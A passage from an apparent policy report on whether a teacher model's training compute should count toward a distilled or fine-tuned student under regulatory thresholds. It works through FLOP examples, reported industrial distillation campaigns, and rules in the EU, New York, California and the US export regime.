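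Scores like these depend on the whole system, not just the model. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) notes that the same model can behave very differently as an agent when its harness changes. The harness is the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. Lù and Reddy compared their models in a common testing framework. A competitor that also copied a better harness could gain further ability without any more training compute.

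### Laboratories' accounts of large-scale distillation

AI companies have accused competitors of distilling their models on a scale far beyond these experiments. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek, all Chinese developers. The prompts concentrated on programming, tool use and multi-step reasoning. DeepSeek also used Claude as a reward model for reinforcement learning by having it grade answers against a list of criteria. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

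In June 2026, Anthropic wrote to two US senators about Alibaba's alleged extraction of Claude responses. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* dates the activity from 22 April to 5 June and counts almost 25,000 accounts. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Fortune* that Anthropic wanted the government's help, but that US export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation.

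The numbers in Anthropic's September report are even larger. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives more than 151 million exchanges for Alibaba between May and July, 23 million for Moonshot in the same months, and 12.1 million for DeepSeek in 14 days of July. Anthropic alleges that Alibaba added a fixed instruction to every request to make Claude reveal its reasoning, then fine-tuned Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 on the results. It also says that Moonshot secretly forwarded about 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's answers, so those customers would have credited Moonshot's Kimi models with abilities the models had not learned.

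That month, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named six firms and called distillation the core of their development strategy, "not merely a supplement". The agencies also dispute DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million because it excludes the cost of the data obtained through distillation. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), they advise providers to take steps such as limiting the depth of reasoning shown to suspected distillers and quietly moving them to weaker models.

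If the accounts are accurate, these companies wanted particular skills and made great efforts to get them. It is much less clear how much ability they gained. An exchange is a request and a response, and nobody outside the companies knows how many responses went into training. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges yielded 2,000 tokens each, that would be about 3 × 10^11 tokens, less than 2% of the text on which it trained Qwen2.5. A model with 30 billion active parameters could learn from all of them with about 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP, which is within MIRI's limit for post-training. The volume alone is a poor guide to the ability gained, because a small number of exchanges can help a lot. s1 nearly doubled its score on AIME with 1,000, far fewer than Alibaba's total or the 150,000 attributed to DeepSeek in the February report.

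Some of the distillation claims don't fit the models' release dates. The three agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in early 2025 and GPT-5 that August, so GPT-5 could only have contributed to later versions. Similarly, Lù and Reddy fine-tuned Qwen3.5 models in an April 2026 paper, before the May-to-July exchanges that Anthropic connects with that series. Alibaba may have used earlier material (the agencies say it distilled Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025), or it may have used the exchanges to train later releases.

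A model's writing style is also a poor guide to how much its developer took from whom. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 attributes nearly every text by Kimi K3 and by Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude, but most texts by Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B to GPT. Yet Alibaba had the most exchanges with Claude, by Anthropic's count.

DeepSeek has denied the central allegation about R1, that it learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. Its researchers told *Nature*'s reviewers this when the journal published the R1 paper in September 2025, though they accepted that the web text used to train the base model would have contained some AI-written material. Experimental evidence also supports the view that distillation explains only part of DeepSeek's progress. R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without worked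 examples, rose from 10% to 71% on AIME 2024 in 8,000 steps, according to Epoch AI. This took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training the base model. The result shows that DeepSeek could produce strong reasoning without copying it from another model, but it doesn't rule out help from other models during pre-training.

Anthropic makes a more limited claim than the agencies do, saying that its competitors' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. Anthropic sells the models in question and uses the allegations to argue for tighter chip exports, so it has an interest in a high estimate. A proper test would be to train the same base model with and without the extracted data and compare the results. The accused companies could do this, but none of the accounts includes such a comparison.

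### What comes from the teacher and what from the base model

Controlled experiments can better separate the teacher's contribution from the starting model's by changing one and keeping the other fixed. Lù and Reddy trained three sizes of Qwen3.5 on the same data. On WebArena, the 9-billion-parameter student scored 41.5%, the 4-billion one 35.2% and the 2-billion one 9.2%. On the long tasks of WorkArena++, the smallest student scored zero before and after training. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 without this training matched the best student on WebArena and scored almost twice as much on the long tasks. DeepSeek's results show the same dependence on the starting model. After training on R1's examples, a 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6% on AIME, while a 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 28.9%.

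With the base model fixed, the quality of the training examples matters more than their number. Muennighoff and colleagues found that 1,000 examples chosen at random, or only for length or variety, gave AIME scores around 30% lower on average than their selected 1,000, while training on all 59,000 gave little improvement over the selected set. Lù and Reddy got more training steps from a weaker teacher, Gemini 3 Flash, than from Gemini 3 Pro (22,707 against 16,353), but the students trained on Flash's steps did substantially worse.

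In these cases, the students mainly learn a way of working. A grader judged only 53.6% of the solutions in s1's training data to be correct, yet the model still improved greatly. It can hardly have learned much mathematics from examples that were wrong almost half the time. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the base model was exposed to a great deal of reasoning during pre-training and that the examples activated an ability it already had. The flat MMLU scores after agent training also suggest that such training adds little knowledge. When the student starts from a finished model, that model supplies most of the knowledge and limits how long a task the student can manage. The teacher supplies methods, such as checking each step or navigating a website reliably, which may be what makes an unimpressive model useful.

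This division is less clear when a student learns from the teacher's probabilities throughout pre-training, as in Busbridge and colleagues' experiments, because the student has no earlier weights to draw on. The term "base model" can be misleading even when a student does have earlier weights. If Alibaba trained Qwen3.5 partly on Claude's and GPT-5's answers, then some of what Lù and Reddy measured as the student's own ability came from earlier teachers.

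None of these experiments shows how much ability a student gains per FLOP used to train its teacher. Busbridge and colleagues found that the teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's final error. If one developer reached that error with 10^24 FLOP and another, using worse methods, needed 10^25, their students would be equally good.

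## Charging a teacher's compute to its student

A teacher's compute affects a student only through the teacher's quality, so no formula gives the correct amount to add to the student's total. Lawmakers have to choose a rule by its consequences. Some rules add part or all of the teacher's compute to the student's total, while others leave the total unchanged and apply a stricter limit to students.

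### One student under six rules

Suppose a teacher with 200 billion active parameters took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and it generates 10 billion tokens of worked answers. A developer uses them to fine-tune a student with 30 billion parameters, whose starting weights took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Generating the answers takes 2 × 200 billion × 10 billion, or 4 × 10^21 FLOP. Fine-tuning takes 6 × 30 billion × 10 billion, or 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP. The limit is 10^25 FLOP. Every rule in the table counts the compute used to train the student's starting weights.

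| Rule | Calculation | Student's total (FLOP) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge nothing for the teacher | 3 × 10^24 + 1.8 × 10^21 | 3.002 × 10^24 | Below the limit |
| Charge only the writing of the answers | 3.002 × 10^24 + 4 × 10^21 | 3.006 × 10^24 | Below the limit |
| Charge the teacher's whole training | 3.006 × 10^24 + 5 × 10^25 | 5.3 × 10^25 | Five times the limit |
| Cover every student of a teacher above the limit | Teacher's 5 × 10^25 against 10^25 | Not needed | Covered |
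| Lower the limit tenfold for students | Student's total against 10^24 | 3.002 × 10^24 | Three times the lower limit |
| Divide the teacher's training among eight students | 3.006 × 10^24 + 5 × 10^25 ÷ 8 | 9.3 × 10^24 | Just below the limit |

If the limit is a cap, the teacher exceeds it too. The choice of rule then matters for students of teachers that remain legal, such as the existing models MIRI's draft would leave in use, and of teachers trained in countries outside the agreement.

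### Charging only for the teacher's answers

Counting the compute the teacher used to generate the answers raises the student's total by about 0.1%. The student would have to train on roughly 12 trillion tokens of the teacher's text, 1,200 times as many as in this case, before its total reached 10^25 FLOP. Counting the teacher's compute can matter when a developer pre-trains a model on a teacher's text, but it makes almost no difference to fine-tuning.

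The charge is still easy to defend as bookkeeping. Someone performed that computation for this student, the charge grows with the amount of text, and the charges for many students never add up to more compute than the teacher used.

Erben and colleagues give a reason for not going further. They argue that even if every developer disclosed everything about the models that helped to train another model, it would be exceptionally hard to work out how much the training of those models had improved the data. Even if someone measured the improvement, they add, there would be no reliable way to convert it back into FLOP. This is a good argument against any charge that claims to be exact, but a legislator could accept it and still choose a crude charge, because charging nothing is also inexact.

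### Charging the teacher's whole training

Charging all of the teacher's training compute to the student brings the student's total to 5.3 × 10^25 FLOP, 94% of which is the teacher's training. Casper and colleagues support counting a teacher that the developer trained itself, because the teacher's training is integral to the student's abilities, even if indirectly. They exempt open resources, so an open teacher from another developer would not count. To stop developers from releasing their own teachers to qualify for the exemption, they suggest still counting anything the same developer released within about six months before the project began.

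The main benefit of full charging is that a developer can't hide a large model behind a small one. Pistillo and Villalobos describe an "incognito" teacher, which a company trains above the threshold, never releases, and uses only to produce a student for sale. If the teacher's training doesn't count, the student appears to have taken little compute to train. Full charging removes this advantage, provided that the regulator looks for unreleased models.

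A serious weakness is that the charge doesn't depend on how much the student learned. A developer who trains on ten of the teacher's answers is charged the same 5 × 10^25 FLOP as one who trains on 10 billion tokens. A law could set a minimum amount of text before the charge applies, but s1 improved greatly from 1,000 examples, so a minimum high enough to exempt incidental contact might also exempt effective distillation.

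Full charging can also make a student illegal when its teacher is legal. If the teacher had taken 9 × 10^24 FLOP, it would be under a cap of 10^25, but the student's total of 1.2 × 10^25 would exceed it. The company could offer the larger model to the public but would have to delete the smaller one. The student would usually be the weaker of the two, though Pistillo and Villalobos cite an experiment on game-playing agents in which a student with several specialist teachers eventually outperformed an agent trained from scratch by 42%.

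### Stricter limits for students

Pistillo and Villalobos propose two remedies that don't require adding the teacher's compute to the student's. A law could cover every student whose teacher exceeds the threshold, regardless of the student's own total. Or it could lower the threshold for students to reflect the compute saved by learning from a teacher, which they estimate to be up to about tenfold. A tenfold reduction would lower the EU threshold for such models to 10^24 FLOP, and would have lowered the American reporting threshold in force when they wrote from 10^26 to 10^25.

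They apply these remedies to "model reuse", which includes distillation and two related methods from reinforcement learning. In kickstarting, trained agents help a new agent learn a task, but the new agent is free to surpass them. In reincarnation, a developer uses an earlier agent to train a new one quickly instead of starting from scratch.

The tenfold figure summarises results that measure different things:

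| Example | Reported saving |
|---|---|
| Orca, taught by ChatGPT and GPT-4 | One-tenth of ChatGPT's compute |
| TinyBERT, taught by BERT | 7.5 times smaller |
| MiniMA, taught by Llama 2 7B | 50 times less compute |
| Kickstarting | 9.6 times fewer steps to match an agent trained from scratch |
| Reincarnation | 10 to 15 times less compute to match the earlier agent, 2 to 5 times to surpass it |
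| The best students in the MiniLLM experiments | 60% less compute for the same performance |

To set a threshold, regulators need to know how much compute a student saves compared with an ordinary model of equal ability. The student's smaller size doesn't establish a saving, since a model smaller than the teacher may also be worse. The MiniLLM experiments come closest to the right comparison, and a 60% saving is only a factor of 2.5. That factor would put the students' limit at 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and the student in the worked case would be legal. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the experiments behind their estimates were not designed to measure savings, and call for better ones.

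Lowering the limit tenfold has the same effect as multiplying the student's total by ten, to about 3 × 10^25. The multiplier is the same for every teacher, so a student of a tiny model that took 10^21 FLOP would face the same lower limit as a student of the most advanced model in the world. If the student's starting weights had taken 8 × 10^23 FLOP, the student would fall below even the lower limit with the same powerful teacher. The law would also have to define "student" carefully. Many developers now train on some text written by models, so a broad definition would turn the lower limit into the general one.

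Covering every student of a large teacher solves both problems, and the regulator only has to determine whether the teacher is above the threshold. But coverage changes abruptly at that threshold, and developers can avoid the rule by adding a generation. If the student in the worked case teaches a third model, that model's teacher has a total of only 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. To prevent this, the law would also have to cover the students of every covered student. A ban written this way would outlaw every descendant of a large model, even a tiny one that sorts email, unless it set a minimum size.

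Pistillo and Villalobos expected few developers to be affected. At the end of 2024, they counted fewer than 20 organisations that had trained a model above 10^25 FLOP and fewer than 40 above 10^24. They also warned that the number could grow quickly because these methods need few resources (six people built Orca, for example).

### Dividing the teacher among its students

Accountants often divide a shared cost among the products that use it. Under that rule, a teacher's only student is charged the full 5 × 10^25 FLOP. With seven students like the one in the worked case, each is charged about 7.1 × 10^24 and has a total of 1.01 × 10^25, slightly over the limit. An eighth student lowers each total to 9.3 × 10^24. A company could therefore make seven illegal models legal by training an eighth, even if nobody ever used it.

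Dividing the teacher's compute in proportion to use would make this trick harder. Suppose the teacher writes 10 trillion tokens over its lifetime, mostly for paying customers. The student learned from 10 billion of them, or a thousandth, so it would be charged 5 × 10^22 FLOP of the teacher's compute, bringing its total to about 3.06 × 10^24 FLOP. The student's share would keep shrinking as the teacher served more customers, and nobody could calculate the final share until the teacher was retired.

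Dividing a teacher's compute among its students makes sense when the totals should match the compute a company used. It is a poor guide to ability, because the eighth student can learn as much from the teacher as the first.

### Probabilities count, text does not

Erben and colleagues count or exclude a teacher's compute depending on what the teacher produces for the student. They give distillation from a teacher that provides "soft labels", meaning its probabilities for each possible next token, as an example of computation that counts, but their annex excludes the generation of reusable synthetic text. In the worked case, the teacher performs about 4 × 10^21 FLOP whether it processes 10 billion tokens to supply probabilities during the student's training or generates 10 billion tokens of text, but the FLOP count only when it supplies probabilities.

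Their reason is rule R1, which includes computation that depends on the current state of the model in training. They regard the teacher's probabilities as tailored to the student and difficult to reuse. That is true of on-policy distillation, which uses the student's own attempts. In the classic method, however, a frozen teacher reading a fixed text gives the same probabilities whichever student is learning, so a developer could save them and use them to train ten students. Under R1's test, saved probabilities should be treated like reusable text, so the example contradicts the rule.

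The contradiction has little effect on the total. For a frozen teacher, Erben and colleagues count only the compute used to run it, which is about 0.1% of the student's compute in the worked case. The total could rise more when two models learn from each other, because Erben and colleagues would then count both models' training, as they do for a generative adversarial network. A teacher that adjusted itself to the student's mistakes could fall under this rule, but they don't specify whether its earlier pre-training would count. If it did, the total would rise almost eighteenfold, to 5.3 × 10^25.

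The paper lists distillation among the unresolved problems and notes that it usually involves direct access to the teacher's internal outputs. That access is a practical reason to treat probabilities differently from text. A developer that has the probabilities normally runs the teacher on its own chips and can log the compute, whereas text may come from another company. A law that adopts this distinction would do better to refer directly to who ran the teacher.

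### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

DeepSeek's V3 and R1 each appear to come from the other. DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on V3 describes fine-tuning V3 on reasoning examples from an internal R1 model, and its January 2025 paper on R1 describes building R1 from V3's base model. A regulator that kept one entry per model name would record each model as an ancestor of the other, and could keep adding their compute together without end.

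The circle disappears once the regulator records each checkpoint in order, because "V3" refers to more than one set of weights:

1. DeepSeek pre-trained V3-Base with 37 billion active parameters on 14.8 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.
2. It produced an internal R1 model through reinforcement learning.
3. It fine-tuned V3-Base, partly on examples from the internal R1 model, and released the result as V3 in December.
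4. It trained the public R1, again starting from V3-Base, and released it in January.

Each training run uses only the results of earlier runs. Suppose the internal R1 model also started from V3-Base, and its reinforcement learning took a fifth as much compute as pre-training, the proportion Epoch AI gives for R1-Zero. Counting each run once gives the released V3 about 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding R1's total to V3's would count V3-Base twice and give 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Under a cap of 5 × 10^24 FLOP, this double counting would wrongly classify V3 as illegal.

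The same sequence suggests that counting the training of V3's teacher, R1, would not greatly increase the training cost DeepSeek reported for V3, which was just under $5.6 million. Casper and colleagues cite that figure as an example of misleading accounting because it omits R1's training, and they conclude that the real cost was much greater. But most of the compute behind R1 was the pre-training of V3-Base, which the $5.6 million already includes. Only R1's additional training is missing. If that cost a fifth as much as V3, it would add about $1.1 million. DeepSeek put it at $294,000 in the version of the R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, after Casper and colleagues had written. That would bring the total to about $5.9 million.

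This calculation may leave out some compute, because the teacher was an earlier version of R1 than the public one. If that version was built on a different base model, the compute for that model belongs in the count too. V3's report also states that its figure excludes earlier research and experiments, which may have been very expensive and which Casper and colleagues would count under their general principle. The true cost of developing V3 could therefore be much greater than $6 million, but R1's training is not good evidence that it was.

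The three US agencies object that DeepSeek's figure omits data obtained from American models. Their objection would matter more under full charging, because one outside teacher trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would increase V3's total more than tenfold.

### New York's distillation clause

New York nearly brought into force a rule that took a model's teacher into account. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, defined a "frontier model" as either a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or a model made from such a model by knowledge distillation, if its own compute cost exceeded $5 million. The second part of the definition covered students of covered teachers, as Pistillo and Villalobos had suggested, but added a minimum compute cost.

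The minimum excluded most fine-tuning. "Compute cost" meant the cost of the final training run at average US cloud prices. At Heim and Koessler's optimistic price of $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, the student's final run in the worked case would cost about $1,300. Including the compute used to train its starting weights would raise the cost to only $2.1 million, so the student would have stayed outside the law however large its teacher was.

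The definition of distillation was also narrow, covering only supervised learning that used a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". A developer could argue that it excluded reinforcement learning with a teacher as the grader, or a student that copied a single skill. It would not have applied to V3's use of R1 either, since the released models are the same size.

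The duties applied only to "large developers", which had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A company whose only frontier model was a $6 million student would have had no duties, even though Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat* reported that the clause was meant to keep companies like DeepSeek subject to New York's rules. As written, the clause would mainly have covered small models that large developers distilled from their own biggest ones.

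The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI development, objected to the clause for a different reason. It argued that the developer of an open teacher would have to assess and reduce every risk from every smaller model distilled from it, which it called impossible. This objection overstates a real burden. The bill did require developers to test whether a frontier model could help someone create another frontier model in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. But a student below the $5 million minimum was not a frontier model, and the bill limited responsibility for harm caused by other people to harm that was foreseeable and preventable.

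Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature would rewrite it. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), she opened the negotiations with a text almost identical to California's SB 53, and legislators then won back a few stronger provisions. The distillation clause was not among them. The amending bill, New York State Senate (2026), repealed and replaced the original article. Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* reports, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

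The official explanations don't mention distillation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul's memorandum, in which she complains of broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity". The findings at the start of the amending bill stress transparency and give no reason for dropping the clause. Tech:NYC, which represents the city's technology industry, welcomed the alignment with California in its *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025) because it would reduce the patchwork of state rules. Most likely, the clause disappeared with the rest of New York's definition when California's replaced it, and nobody in the negotiations insisted on restoring it.

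An unnamed source told Transformer that the change "let China off the hook". Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) also cites a person familiar with the talks, who said the removed provisions included requirements for future models from foreign developers such as DeepSeek. The old clause may have constrained such companies less than either source assumed, given the $100 million condition for large developers.

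MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* concludes that the final law does not cover distilled models. More precisely, distillation no longer brings a model within the law. A student is still a frontier model if its own training exceeds 10^26 operations, but its teacher's training doesn't count towards that figure. The law leaves some room to correct this later, since from 2028 the state office that administers it must send the governor and legislative leaders an annual report, which can recommend amendments.

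### Teachers behind an API

Many developers use a teacher model through an API, which lets their software send requests to a model on another company's computers. They receive text and a bill but usually aren't told how many parameters the teacher has, so they can't use either of the standard compute formulas.

Casper and colleagues would allow an estimate based on public information and the market price of compute. Suppose the 10 billion tokens in the worked case cost $10 per million, or $100,000. At Heim and Koessler's price, that sum would buy about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The true figure is 4 × 10^21, so the estimate is about 36 times too high, largely because the bill also covers the provider's profit, staff and idle chips. Even so, the student's total would rise only to 3.1 × 10^24. A rule that charges for the teacher's answers can therefore work with very poor estimates when the developer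 is only fine-tuning.

An auditor can infer almost nothing from the bill about the teacher's training compute, which full charging also has to count. Two models can have the same price per token even if one took ten times as much compute to train. Casper and colleagues recommend a separate threshold for money spent, partly because an auditor can check a payment when the compute behind it is unknown. But a customer may pay $100,000 for answers from a model that cost hundreds of millions to develop, so a spending threshold would miss the inherited ability that full charging is meant to include.

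A provider could disclose the teacher's total training compute to its customers, or to the regulator in confidence. Dividing that compute among the teacher's students would require more information, including how many other students there are. Only the provider might know that number, and its customers may conceal students from it. A rule that covers every student of a large teacher would require the least disclosure, since the provider would only have to state whether the teacher exceeds the limit. If a provider refused, the law could treat the teacher as above the limit, which would give developers a reason to choose teachers whose providers cooperate.

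An honest customer can still misidentify the teacher, because providers update models behind the same product name and may send different requests to different models. The US agencies, for example, recommend quietly downgrading suspected distillers to weaker models. A developer could therefore declare a teacher that generated only part of its data, and only the provider's logs would show which model generated the rest.

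## Counting fine-tuning and continued training

A fine-tuned model's origin is easier to establish than a distilled model's, because the developer has the original weights. Lawmakers still have to decide how much the further training adds to the model's compute total, and whether the company that did it becomes responsible for the model. These are separate questions. The EU rules, for example, count Llama's training towards Tülu 405B's total, but do not make AllenAI its provider merely for the preference tuning. Under a cap, the total determines whether a model is legal, and the rule on responsibility determines who must report the model, answer questions about it or delete it.

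### The EU's one-third test

A company that modifies another company's general-purpose model becomes a provider in the EU only if it causes a "significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". PYMNTS, a business news site, quotes this wording from the Commission's guidelines. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) adds that the Commission will assess each case individually. To make the standard usable, the Commission generally presumes a significant change when:

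compute used for the modification > 1/3 × original model's training compute

The one-third compute threshold is only an "indicative criterion", as Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* points out, so a modification that used less compute but changed a model drastically could in principle make the modifier a provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* leaves less room for this, since it says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original model's compute.

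Many modifiers don't know how much compute the original model took. If a modifier can't be expected to know or estimate the figure, the Commission substitutes a fixed one. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, the threshold is then a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original model poses systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) if it doesn't.

The substitute thresholds are usually stricter than a third of the original model's actual training compute. Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and a third of that is about 1.27 × 10^25, nearly four times the substitute for models with systemic risk. For an original model without systemic risk that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the actual threshold is 3 × 10^24, which is 90 times the substitute. A modifier therefore has a strong reason to obtain the original's training compute or make a defensible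 estimate of it, and a provider that publishes the figure makes its model more attractive to build on.

Because the threshold is a fraction of the original model's training compute, it is higher for models trained with more compute. A company could use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B further without becoming a provider under the test. If it used the same compute to train a model from scratch, the EU would presume that the model posed systemic risk.

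The test applies only to parties independent of the original provider. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that further training by the original provider, or on its behalf, never creates a new model, since it belongs to the same lifecycle. Suppose a model took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train and somebody trains it further with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. If the original provider does this, it updates its existing documentation. An independent company that does the same training becomes the provider of a new model, although the Commission limits its duties to the modification.

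If the independent company stays below a third, the original provider remains responsible for the version it released, but the modified version normally has no provider of its own. The company that modified it has none of the duties the Act places on providers of general-purpose models. Regulators can tolerate this with a threshold, because the Act allows both versions on the market anyway. If a cap used the same test, there might be nobody clearly responsible for an illegal model.

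### California's SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, specifies what counts toward a model's total compute but gives less detail about those who modify models. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that this figure combines the initial training with later fine-tuning or modifications, which is broad enough to include reinforcement learning. A model that took 9 × 10^25 operations to pre-train and another 2 × 10^25 in later training is therefore a frontier model. New York's amended RAISE Act adopted California's definition.

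Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes the definition of who is responsible as anyone who has "trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". The definition does not exempt further training that is only a small share of the total. If an open model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, a student who fine-tunes it overnight ends up with a model above the limit, and whether the student "trained" that model is open to argument. The answer would seldom matter in practice, because the main duties apply to large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists those duties as publishing a safety framework, assessing catastrophic risks and issuing transparency reports.

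SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have set an explicit threshold for companies that modify models. The text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) defined a covered model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have created another covered model and made the company that did it a developer with its own duties. Below that threshold, the original developer would have had to take reasonable care that modified copies did not pose unreasonable risks of mass casualties or comparable harm.

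The bill's threshold equals 30% of the original model's compute if the original used exactly 10^26 operations, which is close to the EU's one-third, and 3% if the original used ten times as much. A fixed threshold gives modifiers the same compute limit however large the original was, and to apply it they only need to know that the bill covered the original.

The bill was less clear about starting models below 10^26 operations. Pistillo and Villalobos conclude that fine-tuning these models apparently wouldn't have counted towards the limit. On that reading, a developer could have trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and continued with another 9 × 10^25 without reaching the limit. But a court could have decided the opposite, because SB 1047 defined fine-tuning as adjusting the weights of a covered model or a derivative of one. Further training of an uncovered model was therefore not "fine-tuning"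 under the bill, and could have counted as ordinary training towards the 10^26 limit.

The cost conditions left another gap. Among fine-tuned copies, the bill's category of "covered model derivative" included only those whose fine-tuning used at most 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. At Heim and Koessler's price of $7 million for 10^25 operations, $10 million pays for about 1.4 × 10^25. Under the bill's literal wording, a fine-tune below that amount produced neither a covered model nor a derivative. The legislature almost certainly did not intend this, because elsewhere the bill required developers to guard against unsafe modifications and listed the removal of safeguards as one kind of modification, and training a model to stop refusing requests can cost less than $10 million.

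### The 25% share in the US export rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, came closest to prohibiting further training with its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule required a licence to export the weights of any closed-weight model (one whose weights the developer has not published) trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to the National Law Review, the count covered pre-training and all later training.

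The rule also created "validated end users", data-centre operators that could receive large numbers of advanced chips under agreed conditions, which AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces. In countries outside a favoured list, these operators needed permission from BIS to train a controlled model, but they could fine-tune one without it if the fine-tuning took no more than 25% of the original model's training operations. For an original trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, the limit was 3 × 10^25. Under a note to the rule, fine-tuned and quantised versions of controlled foreign-made weights also remained controlled.

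BIS set a separate threshold for models built on published weights. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, the rule controlled such a model only if the additional training exceeded the higher of 2.5 × 10^25 operations and 25% of the operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model. On this reading, the threshold could rise when anyone published a larger model, even if the developer had started from a different one. Perkins Coie joins the two amounts with "or", which could mean that exceeding either one was enough. If the 25% came to 10^25 operations, a developer that added 1.5 × 10^25 would have needed a licence under that second reading but not under ArentFox Schiff's.

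The rule was never tested in practice because in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, BIS announced in a press release that it would rescind the rule and publish a regulation to formalise the decision. Pillsbury reports that in November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General whether the press release was a rule, a question about whether the government had changed the law by announcement alone.

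### Why Pistillo and Villalobos draw the line at 15%

Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting fine-tuning toward the compute total only when the extra compute is enough to produce a detectable improvement in general ability. This test is meant to separate ordinary fine-tuning from retraining that a developer merely labels as fine-tuning. They oppose counting all fine-tuning because the total would then include the training that makes a model follow instructions and behave acceptably, and because no regulator could track tens of thousands of small modifications.

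They derive the figure from the Chinchilla scaling law, which researchers at DeepMind fitted to the results of many pre-training runs. It relates training compute to loss, the model's error in predicting text. From the Chinchilla data, Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that loss varies by about 1% (one standard deviation) for reasons unrelated to compute, so they require a fall of 2% to be 95% confident of a real improvement. They treat loss as falling with compute raised to the power 0.15:

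new loss ÷ old loss = (new compute ÷ old compute)^−0.15

Setting the left side to 0.98 gives:

new compute ÷ old compute = 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

A developer therefore needs 14.4% more compute, which the proposal rounds up to 15% to avoid false positives. Fine-tuning would count towards the limit only if it used more than 15% of the model's training compute, "in one instance or in the aggregate". The proposal would also require developers to notify the regulator when they cross that threshold, as the EU does at 10^25 FLOP.

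The calculation probably understates the compute needed to improve a model. In the Chinchilla formula, loss never falls below about 1.69, however much compute a developer uses, and the exponent of roughly 0.15 applies only to the part above that floor. The formula predicts a loss of about 1.94 for Chinchilla itself, so only about an eighth of the loss is reducible. Cutting the whole loss by 2% means removing about 16% of the reducible part, which takes roughly three times the compute rather than 14.4% more. If the 2% refers to the reducible part alone, the 14.4% figure is correct, but the improvement is much smaller and harder to detect.

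Exempting additions below 15% of the original compute also makes the reported total jump at that threshold. Suppose the limit is 10^25 FLOP and the original model took 9 × 10^24. A developer that adds 1.3 × 10^24, or 14.4%, still reports 9 × 10^24, although the true total is 1.03 × 10^25. A developer that adds 1.4 × 10^24, or 15.6%, must report 1.04 × 10^25. If the limit were a cap, the first model would be legal and the second illegal, although the two are almost identical and both exceed the cap.

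Pistillo and Villalobos argue that the burden would fall only on large organisations. By the estimate they use, training a model with 10^26 FLOP cost around $100 million, so 15% of that compute would cost about $15 million. They also write that under their rule a model developed with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP would fall within the American threshold of 10^26 then in force. This seems to be a mistake, because such a model would need another 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP to reach the threshold, more than five times the compute used in its original training. Fine-tuning with exactly 15% of the original compute takes a model past 10^26 only if the original training used at least 8.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

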